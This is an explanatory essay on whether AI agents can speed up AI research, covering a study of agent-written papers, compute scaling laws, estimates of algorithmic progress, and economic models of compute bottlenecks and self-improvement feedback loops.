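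Both agents left more than half of their credit unspent, although they were encouraged to use it and could check the balance at any time. The trade publication R&D World puts their spending at $1,130 and $1,235. The unspent money might have helped a better researcher, but these agents probably wouldn't have used it well. When the team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model spent the full $3,000 in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes. Some extra computing did help, since earlier trials of Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning produced even worse papers.

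On NanoGPT, an agent can compare training times within minutes to see whether a change helped and decide which program to keep. The research agents had AI reviewers as a substitute, and their own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds. An agent can't learn what to try next from a rejection alone. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they needed to change the experiments or start again.

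Reviewers' scores might serve as the numerical target, but both AI and human reviewers have problems. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper, because both papers were poor. Human reviewers are expensive and disagree with each other. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. An improvement curve for open-ended research would need many such judgements for every version and budget, which is probably why nobody seems to have published one.

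The study is small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that recursive self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. Newer models might do better, since Opus 4.8 averages about 0.24 on the Vals RSI Index, well below the current leaders. But two clear rejections are a good reason not to treat a high score on optimisation tasks as a measure of general research ability.

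Anthropic draws a similar distinction. Mythos Preview beat the human thresholds on nearly all the automated research tasks, but Anthropic judged that it wasn't close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

How much this matters depends on the share of AI progress that comes from work with a clear numerical target. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Two of the study's researchers take a different view in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They expect agents to speed up narrow work, such as making systems more efficient, but doubt that this will lead to explosive progress.

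Suppose agents do the measurable part of research 100 times faster and the rest at the same speed as before. Research as a whole would go about twice as fast if the measurable part is half the work, and about 17 times as fast if it is 95%. An agent's expenditure horizon on NanoGPT would be the same in both cases. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research.

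## What do scaling laws say about training with limited compute?

Researchers fit a scaling law by changing the compute budget while keeping the training recipe fixed, whereas they draw an improvement curve by changing the system under a fixed budget.

### The first fits

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Loss followed power laws, meaning that each doubling of an input multiplied the loss by the same factor. For training compute C, spent as well as possible, the law was:

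L = (C₀/C)^0.050

C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as the model's vocabulary. Each doubling of C multiplies the loss by 2^−0.050, or about 0.966, so the loss falls by 3.4%. The trend must flatten out at some point, as Kaplan and colleagues noted, because the formula lets the loss approach zero as compute grows, and nobody can predict text perfectly.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute on bigger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Over the next two years, developers built models with hundreds of billions of parameters but trained most of them on only about 300 billion tokens.

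Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found instead that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. An older model, Gopher, was trained with the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Most of the gain probably came from dividing the compute differently, though the researchers also changed the optimiser and made small changes to the data. They had no other comparable pair of runs at that scale.

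### Splitting a fixed compute budget

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too small a model, and the third is the extra loss from too little training data. Together, these are the reducible loss. Researchers estimate A, B, E, α and β from the training runs.

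Training compute is roughly:

C ≈ 6ND

Processing a token takes a model about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

With C fixed, a larger model leaves less compute for data, since D = C/(6N). The reducible loss R then depends only on N:

R = A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the first term and raises the second. The best N is where the slope is zero, which happens when:

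α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At that point, making the model 1% bigger would help exactly as much as the matching loss of data would hurt. Solving for N and D gives:

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). Putting these back into the formula makes both terms shrink with the same power of C, so the reducible loss follows a simple law:

R = K × C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β)

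K is a constant made up of the fitted values.

The published values need care. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the colours of dots in a chart and refitted the formula. They got noticeably different values:

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| α (model size) | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β (data) | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
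| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| γ (compute) | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Fall in reducible loss per doubling of compute | 10.2% | 11.6% |
| Compute needed to halve reducible loss | 88 times | 49 times |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The original exponents in the table come from comments in the paper's source file. The paper rounds them to 0.34 and 0.28, which gives a fall of 10.1% per doubling.

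The original fit was poor because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over their runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop too early. This also made their estimates look far too precise. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such narrow confidence intervals would have required about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably did fewer than 500. Reading losses from colours introduces errors of about 0.01, but the new fit agrees with the 20 tokens per parameter used to train Chinchilla and with the two other methods in the original paper.

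### What is constant, and what shrinks

Gopher's training budget was 5.76 × 10²³ computing operations. With that budget, the 2024 fit recommends 72 billion parameters and 1.33 trillion tokens, close to Chinchilla's design. The predicted loss is 1.974, of which 0.157 is reducible. The table shows what happens as the budget doubles, with that first budget as one unit:

| Training compute | Reducible loss | Fall from the row above | Fall per extra unit of compute |
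|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.157 | | |
| 2 | 0.139 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.123 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 0.109 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| 16 | 0.096 | 0.013 | 0.002 |

Each doubling of training compute removes the same proportion of the remaining reducible loss, 11.6%. In this narrow sense, scaling laws have constant returns to each doubling. The absolute fall in loss shrinks with each doubling. The gain per extra unit of compute shrinks much faster, by over 90% between the first doubling and the fourth, because each doubling takes twice as much extra compute as the one before.

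Even the first doubling lowers the total loss by less than 1%, since most of the loss is irreducible. The estimate of the reducible loss depends on E, the irreducible loss, which nobody can observe directly. The standard error of E in the 2024 fit is 0.03, nearly a fifth of the reducible loss at this budget. In the original fit, E is lower and the reducible loss is 0.225, so one doubling removes 0.023 rather than the 0.018 in the 2024 fit.

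### Algorithmic progress as a multiplier

A better recipe reaches the same loss with less compute. Researchers usually treat this as a multiplier M on training compute, and call the product of M and C effective compute. The law becomes:

R = K × (M × C)^(−γ)

Doubling M then has the same effect as doubling C. Chinchilla's better split is an example. According to the 2024 fit, a run with the best split would have needed about half of Gopher's compute to match Gopher's predicted loss, so the compute-equivalent gain was about 2.

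To estimate how fast M grows, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gave model size and data each their own multiplier, growing exponentially with the calendar year Y:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly growth rates. Because compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b even if actual compute stays the same. The researchers fitted the rates to about 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a 2.7-fold gain per year, usually rounded to 3.

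If that pace continued and the 2024 exponents still held, a developer with fixed training compute would cut its reducible loss by about 16% a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about 5-fold per year, which alone would cut reducible loss by about 25%. This is consistent with Ho and colleagues' finding that extra compute contributed more than better algorithms between 2012 and 2023.

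The weakness of this method is that M is whatever compute and data do not explain. The model also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time, which Anson Ho calls clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. By one argument, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than his paper's estimate, and Ho calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

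### Why the estimates range from 3 to 60

Newer estimates use benchmark scores instead of loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score. They then related each model's score S to its training compute C:

S = k × log C + b

The slope k is how much the score rises with compute, and b represents the quality of the recipe. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, since models in the same generation share a recipe. The average slope was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly efficiency gain is therefore a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

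The estimated efficiency gain is sensitive to the slope k because the calculation divides by it. The Llama 2 models have a slope of 0.20, which implies a gain of about 4-fold per year, while the Llama 3.1 models have a slope of 0.12, which implies about 20-fold. The full range of estimates is 1-fold to 50-fold per year. The rise in score at fixed training compute is less uncertain, at 0.1 to 0.5 points per year. For comparison, GPT-5 scores 0.56 points more than GPT-4.5.

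The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing ability falls. For each of several benchmark levels, it fits a line over time to the compute of the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The median slope was a 16-fold fall in compute per year, and a weighted average gave 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60.

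| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 | Pre-training compute needed for a given loss, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 1 to 50 | Training compute needed for a given benchmark score, based on frontier models |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 | Training compute needed to match an ability that another model already has, 2023–2025 |
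| Epoch AI | 10 times | 2 to 50 | One researcher's best guess for all training, including work after pre-training |

The 60-fold figure depends heavily on one benchmark level, where the compute needed appeared to fall 30,000-fold per year, based on six models released within seven months. Without that level, the weighted average drops from 57-fold to about 25-fold. The median is more trustworthy, and the author's own overall estimate is 20-fold.

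Catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier, partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's ability with 3% of its training compute. But that 3% excludes the compute used to train the original, just as AIDE₈₅'s cost per task excludes the eight-day search. For progress at the frontier, where there is no stronger model to copy, the estimates of 3 and 6 are more relevant, though neither is precise.

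"Algorithmic progress" is a slightly misleading name, since better training data may account for most of it. Expressing it as a single multiplier also implies that a recipe's advantage is the same at every scale of compute, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes. Falling prices are an even worse measure of algorithmic progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites declines of 9- to 900-fold per year in the price of a fixed level of ability, but these also reflect cheaper hardware and companies' pricing decisions.

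### Extending the curve too far

A scaling law can fit small training runs almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about large ones. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the standard formula to four published sets of runs in the usual way, then searched for other parameter values that matched the data at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest training budget in each set, the most optimistic and most pessimistic estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

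Part of the spread arose because the usual fitting method doesn't reliably find the best fit. But finding it doesn't solve the problem, because on artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed 75-fold. So if someone extends an old recipe's curve that far and finds a new recipe ten times as efficient, the gain could easily be an artefact of the fit. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in another popular method, which fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget to find the best model size.

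The formula itself may also be wrong. By adding separate terms for size and data, it implies that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that large models benefit more, and proposed a formula in which the two interact:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

In tests on the largest runs in two data sets, this reduced the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% in one, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% in the other. The best split still minimises the sum in brackets, so reducible loss remains a power law in compute, with an exponent of kγ instead of γ, and still falls by a constant proportion with each doubling. The two formulas differ much more on how to spend the compute. At the frontier, they give optimal ratios of data to parameters that differ 100-fold.

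### When data run out

The standard formula assumes that a developer can always get more text. Suppose the developer in the earlier example has only 1.33 trillion tokens and never repeats them. All extra compute then has to go into a bigger model, and the data term stays at 0.077. The formula and its exponents are the same, but reducible loss no longer falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of compute. The first doubling still cuts it by 11%, but the tenth cuts it by only 2.3%, and no amount of compute brings it below 0.077.

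Developers can repeat their data with little penalty at first. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) puts the penalty for up to four passes at about 0.5% of the loss. Further passes help less and less. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes a model in which the value of repeated tokens decays exponentially, so repeating a dataset can never make it worth more than some fixed amount of fresh text.

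In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant (2026) points out that the standard formula counts the tokens a model has processed but not how many of them were different. It also cannot represent overfitting, where a large model memorises a small data set and gets worse on new text. Bryant's replacement includes both effects and reduces to the standard formula when data are plentiful. It predicted the results of larger runs more accurately than rival formulas on all the published sets of language-model runs he tried.

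Developers can also paraphrase old text or generate new text with another model. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) converts each such token into an equivalent amount of fresh data, so the old formula applies again. But the conversion rate depends on how developers make the tokens, and a better method would raise it. This improvement requires no change to the model or the training algorithm, and it might need a lot of compute that the training budget doesn't include.

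### Reinforcement learning

Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning after pre-training. The usual measure there is the pass rate, the share of problems a model solves, which can't exceed 100%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) models it with an S-shaped curve, which *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes as:

P(C) = P₀ + (P_max − P₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

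P₀ is the starting pass rate, P_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and s sets the steepness. Some researchers instead use a straight line, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of percentage points. Returns in pre-training are constant in a different sense, because each doubling lowers loss by the same proportion.

A straight line and an S-curve are hard to tell apart in the middle of the curve. Suppose a model's pass rate starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 80%, and s is 1. As compute doubles from half of C_mid to C_mid and again to twice C_mid, the pass rate goes from 40% to 50% to 60%. For the next two doublings, a straight line predicts 70% and 80%, while the S-curve gives 68% and 73%. The 2-point gap after the first of these doublings is barely enough to distinguish them, but the 7-point gap after the second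 is enough.

In tests, both formulas fitted the observed range very well. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports reliable predictions for mathematics at up to twice the observed compute, with more variation on coding and planning. A prediction one doubling ahead is useful for managing a training run, but it provides little evidence about whether reinforcement learning will keep improving performance at a hundred times the budget.

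### Compute used after training

The best split minimises loss for a given training budget, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model after training. In the earlier example, a model with half as many parameters could reach the same loss with 2.5 times as much data. It would take 26% more compute to train, but would then need half as much for each token it processed. The savings would offset the extra training compute after about 2 trillion tokens, which a popular model could easily reach. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers deliberately train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter for this reason. Such a model looks inefficient if researchers count only its training compute.

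Developers can also use more compute at inference to get better answers from the same model, and the standard formula has no term for this. A commenter on the LessWrong version of MIRI's post pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 on the benchmark index with reasoning and 41 without. An analysis that records only training compute would count all 9 points as algorithmic progress. Part of the gain is algorithmic progress, because developers had to work out how to train models to reason, but part comes from using more compute for each answer. Another commenter argued that training compute used to be a good proxy for the cost of an ability, but no longer is because of reasoning models.

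### From loss to benchmark scores

Scaling laws predict loss, but most people care about what a model can do. A small difference in loss can come with a large difference in ability. The 2024 fit predicts that Chinchilla's loss is only about 1.3% lower than Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. But it did worse than Gopher on four of the 62 tasks in BIG-bench, another set of tests.

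Performance on individual tasks is much less predictable than loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on how task scores change with pre-training loss. The results closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks but levels off or gets worse on others. Average loss can hide these differences because it combines errors on every kind of token.

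*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), however, proposes a formula that predicts benchmark accuracy directly from training compute, without first predicting loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work showing that loss corresponds well to ability across model sizes and architectures, as long as the pre-training data stay the same. That condition seriously limits the use of loss to measure progress over several years, because developers keep changing their data.

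Scaling laws fitted to pre-training runs also can't predict how much post-training will change a model's abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training a model to follow instructions after pre-training can substantially change its benchmark scores without any change in pre-training compute. Two models with the same loss and the same pre-training budget can therefore differ greatly in ability.

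## Can research speed up if the compute for experiments stays fixed?

A scaling law predicts what a given training recipe will achieve with more compute, but it leaves out how anyone finds a better recipe. Economists model that search with a research production function, a formula for how quickly research input turns into better technology. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI in this form:

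dA/dt = θ × A^φ × R^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is its improvement per year, R is research input and θ is a constant. λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If it is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. φ describes how past progress affects further progress, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ / A^(1−φ)

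If φ is below 1, the same team makes a smaller percentage gain each year as A rises. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that φ was well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady growth took more and more research effort.

### When AI supplies the labour

The returns to research, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives the example that r is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency. This is a different quantity from the constant returns to training compute in a scaling law. In the formula above, r = λ/(1−φ).

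Suppose λ is 1. Efficiency then depends only on S, the total research input so far:

A = S^r

Both A and S start at 1. Now suppose AI takes over all the research labour and runs on a fixed number of chips. The AI workforce can grow only as better algorithms make each AI researcher cheaper to run, so the research done per year is proportional to A:

dS/dt = k × A = k × S^r

(dS/dt)/S = k × S^(r−1)

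The left side of the last line is the growth rate of S, and efficiency grows r times as fast. As S rises, the right side falls if r is below 1, stays the same if r is 1, and rises if r is above 1. Progress therefore slows, stays exponential or accelerates.

The table shows three rounds of research. Each round doubles cumulative research input, and the first takes 12 months. At the end of each round, the AI workforce gets the algorithms developed in that round.

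| r | Gain in efficiency per round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.62 times | 12 months | 14.8 months | 18.2 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.3 | 2.46 times | 12 months | 9.7 months | 7.9 months |

Round 2 requires twice as much research as round 1. With r at 0.7, the workforce has grown 1.62-fold, so round 2 takes 12 × 2/1.62 = 14.8 months. With r at 1.3, the workforce more than doubles, so round 2 takes less time than round 1.

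If the rounds in the bottom row kept shrinking at that rate, infinitely many of them would fit into about 64 months. But a company can't train and test a new model in a minute. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) presents a proof that growth can't approach infinity at a finite date unless the time each round takes rapidly approaches zero. If every round took a full year and r = 1.3, efficiency would grow 2.5-fold in the first year, 2.8-fold in the second and 3.4-fold in the third. That is faster than exponential growth, but efficiency stays finite at every date.

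Ideas get harder to find in all three rows. Even with r at 1.3, φ is only 0.23, so a team of constant size would progress more and more slowly. This growing difficulty lowers r, but it rules out acceleration only if r falls to 1 or below. People often treat it as a refutation anyway. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a blog post from November 2026, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of AI research and concluded that ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

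Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, on the boundary. They divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency roughly tripled each year. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. Treating research input as also tripling each year gives r = ln 3/ln 3 = 1.

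This can't settle which side of the boundary AI research is on. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is one Epoch AI researcher's best guess for all training, r is about 2.1. The method also assumes that efficiency has grown at a steady rate. It counts chips as research input, so an r of 1 describes a period when labour and experiment compute grew together.

### When experiments need chips

A "software intelligence explosion" is an acceleration that comes from better algorithms alone, on fixed hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the hypothesis that AI systems able to do all of AI research would start one. Sceptics often reply that the hardware would limit these systems, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

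If each experiment occupies one researcher and 1,000 chips for a week, a company with 50,000 chips can keep 50 researchers busy. Adding more researchers doesn't help, whether they are people or a million copies of an AI system. But perhaps the extra researchers could plan experiments more carefully, drop bad ideas sooner, or learn as much from a run on 100 chips as from one on 1,000. Then labour can partly replace compute, and the company keeps gaining from a larger workforce.

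Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per worker. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes. When it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits what the other can do. Whitfill and Wu combine the two inputs with a standard formula:

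R = (γ × E^ρ + (1−γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

E is experiment compute, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute. When σ = 1, research input is R = E^γ × L^(1−γ). The table shows how R changes as labour grows, with E fixed at 1 and the two inputs weighted equally (γ = 0.5).

| Labour | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
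| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

With σ at 0.5, no amount of labour can raise research input above 2. Once research input gets close to that ceiling, progress slows, and each doubling of cumulative research takes about twice as long as the one before, even if r is 1.3.

Whitfill and Wu show that the condition for acceleration depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, as before. If σ equals 1, only the labour portion of research input grows, so r must exceed 1/(1−γ). If labour accounts for a third of research input, roughly the share of salaries in one 2024 estimate of training costs, r must exceed 3. If σ is below 1, φ must exceed 1. Ideas would then get easier to find as efficiency rises, and even a human team of constant size would produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

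But the ceiling can be high. With σ at 0.9 and equal weights, research input can still rise 512-fold before reaching the limit set by fixed compute. So a σ below 1 rules out endless acceleration, but σ must be well below 1 to rule out a large temporary acceleration.

### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. Their regression equation follows from the assumption that companies minimise costs:

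ln(E/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

Here w is the wage and p is the price of a computing operation. The estimated σ is 2.58, which means that when labour became twice as expensive relative to compute, companies used about six times as much compute per employee. On this estimate, labour and compute are strong substitutes, and fixed compute wouldn't prevent research from speeding up.

Their second specification replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. The reasoning is that an idea that works on a small model may fail on a big one, so experiments have to grow along with the models. The estimate of σ was −0.10. σ can't be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

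The two answers differ because the price of an operation fell while the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose. For example, if the price of an operation halves while the largest training runs grow tenfold, a frontier-scale experiment costs five times as much. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. This makes operations look like a substitute for labour, because the share grew as operations got cheaper. It makes frontier-scale experiments look like a complement, because the share grew even as those experiments got more expensive, presumably because labour couldn't replace them.

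Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which specification is right. They point out that adding training compute to the regression completely changed the estimate of σ, which shouldn't have happened if the first specification were correct. However, the data for the second specification are worse.

The worst problem is that they had no measurements of research compute for most companies and years. They took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of frontier-scale experiments, one of the two inputs in the second specification, the same for every company and year. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so the excellent fit (an R² of 0.98) is weak evidence for that specification. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in the same year is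 very different, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't bias σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

The other data are patchy too. Headcounts include sales and operations staff, many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites, and the mix of chips is partly guessed. Both results held up in Whitfill and Wu's checks, but those checks can't make up for missing data. Cunningham and colleagues, whose team includes both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

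Companies could find out more directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to save money. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would barely help but doubling both would help a lot, researchers and compute are complements.

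Even if σ is low, there are ways around a shortage of chips, but better algorithms may not be one of them. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also make the best models better for the same compute, so a company still has to test its ideas on full-sized training runs. Better extrapolation from small models would help more. If researchers can learn about a full-sized model from one a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand tests with the compute for one full-sized run. AI researchers who could learn the same from a model a ten-thousandth of the size could run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips.

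### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues sidestep σ by asking how much total research effort rises when AI systems get better, whatever the reason. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies the three links of the loop:

r × e × c > 1

The first link, r, is the returns to research. The second, e, is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The third, c, is how many ECI points a given proportional gain in algorithmic efficiency adds. Epoch AI's data on training compute suggest that c is about 6.5, so doubling efficiency would add about 4.5 points.

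If r is 1, the condition holds when e is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research more than about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the current value of e at no more than about 9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Multiplying the three links gives a loop strength of 0.56, where 1 is the threshold.

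A fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues say. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. The two parts of the calculation also concern different models, since the staff survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

Another reason to expect a lower figure when compute is fixed is that the survey measures how much faster people work, and people are only one input to research. The last column below assumes that σ is 1 and that labour makes up a third of research input.

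| Gain in staff productivity over 16 ECI points | Loop strength if research speeds up as much as staff do | Loop strength if labour is a third of research input |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 0.19 |

All these values are below 1, but the true value could be above 1. If r is 2.1 instead of 1, every figure roughly doubles, and the 0.56 becomes 1.2. An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those added about 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think e has probably been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

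In a METR note about the paper, two of its authors say the second link, the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress, is the least certain of the three. They describe the calibration as "very loose".

Another way to estimate e is from spending. If AI labour enters research in the usual way, e equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a number that compares better models with more copies of the same model. An older study suggests that this number is between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, e would reach the 15% threshold only if companies spent about half their research budgets on running AI agents. No company publishes this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not report the starting share.

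Cunningham and colleagues also describe how an acceleration could start and then stall. Suppose two stages of training use equal amounts of compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The whole run becomes 1.8 times as efficient, and further improvements to that stage alone cannot make the run more than twice as efficient. Research would speed up for a while, then slow again unless AI also improved the other stage.

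Fixed training compute might cause a similar stall. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives evidence that many algorithmic gains are much larger in big training runs than in small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm is useless until a company has enough training compute to exploit it, so under fixed compute, new algorithms would eventually stop improving models. But companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. If their compute stopped growing, they would have good reason to look for algorithms that suit the compute they had.

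The two METR authors don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and they say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That seems a fair reading, since plausible inputs to the calculation give answers from 0.05 to 1.2.

### A reproduction number for improvements

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* reaches a similar threshold by a different route, borrowing an idea from the study of epidemics. Its reproduction number describes how an extra improvement in AI carries over from one development cycle to the next:

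reproduction number = closure × gain / hardening

The gain is how much an improvement could raise research productivity. Closure is the fraction of that gain that remains after testing, integration and deployment in the next system. Hardening is how much harder research becomes as capability rises. The reproduction number is the gain times closure, divided by hardening. If an improvement could raise productivity by 10%, closure is 60%, and research gets 8% harder, the reproduction number is 6/8 = 0.75, and the effects of the improvement fade over successive cycles. If closure rises to 90%, the number becomes 9/8, and the effects grow.

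In the basic model, more compute speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. A company with a reproduction number of 0.75 and a very large budget could therefore advance quickly without self-amplification, while one with a number of 1.1 might look unremarkable for years. The length of a cycle also limits growth. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and half-year cycles, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most 44% a year, however much research the company does in each cycle.

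The model also covers companies that learn from each other. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each picks up improvements from the other worth 0.4. The reproduction number for the pair is then 1.1. An estimate for a single company, such as the one for Anthropic above, could miss a loop that runs through the whole industry.

The paper's scenarios vary only the gain. Without any feedback, AI reaches general competence in 24 years, a date chosen to match expert surveys.

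| Gain | Years to general competence | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
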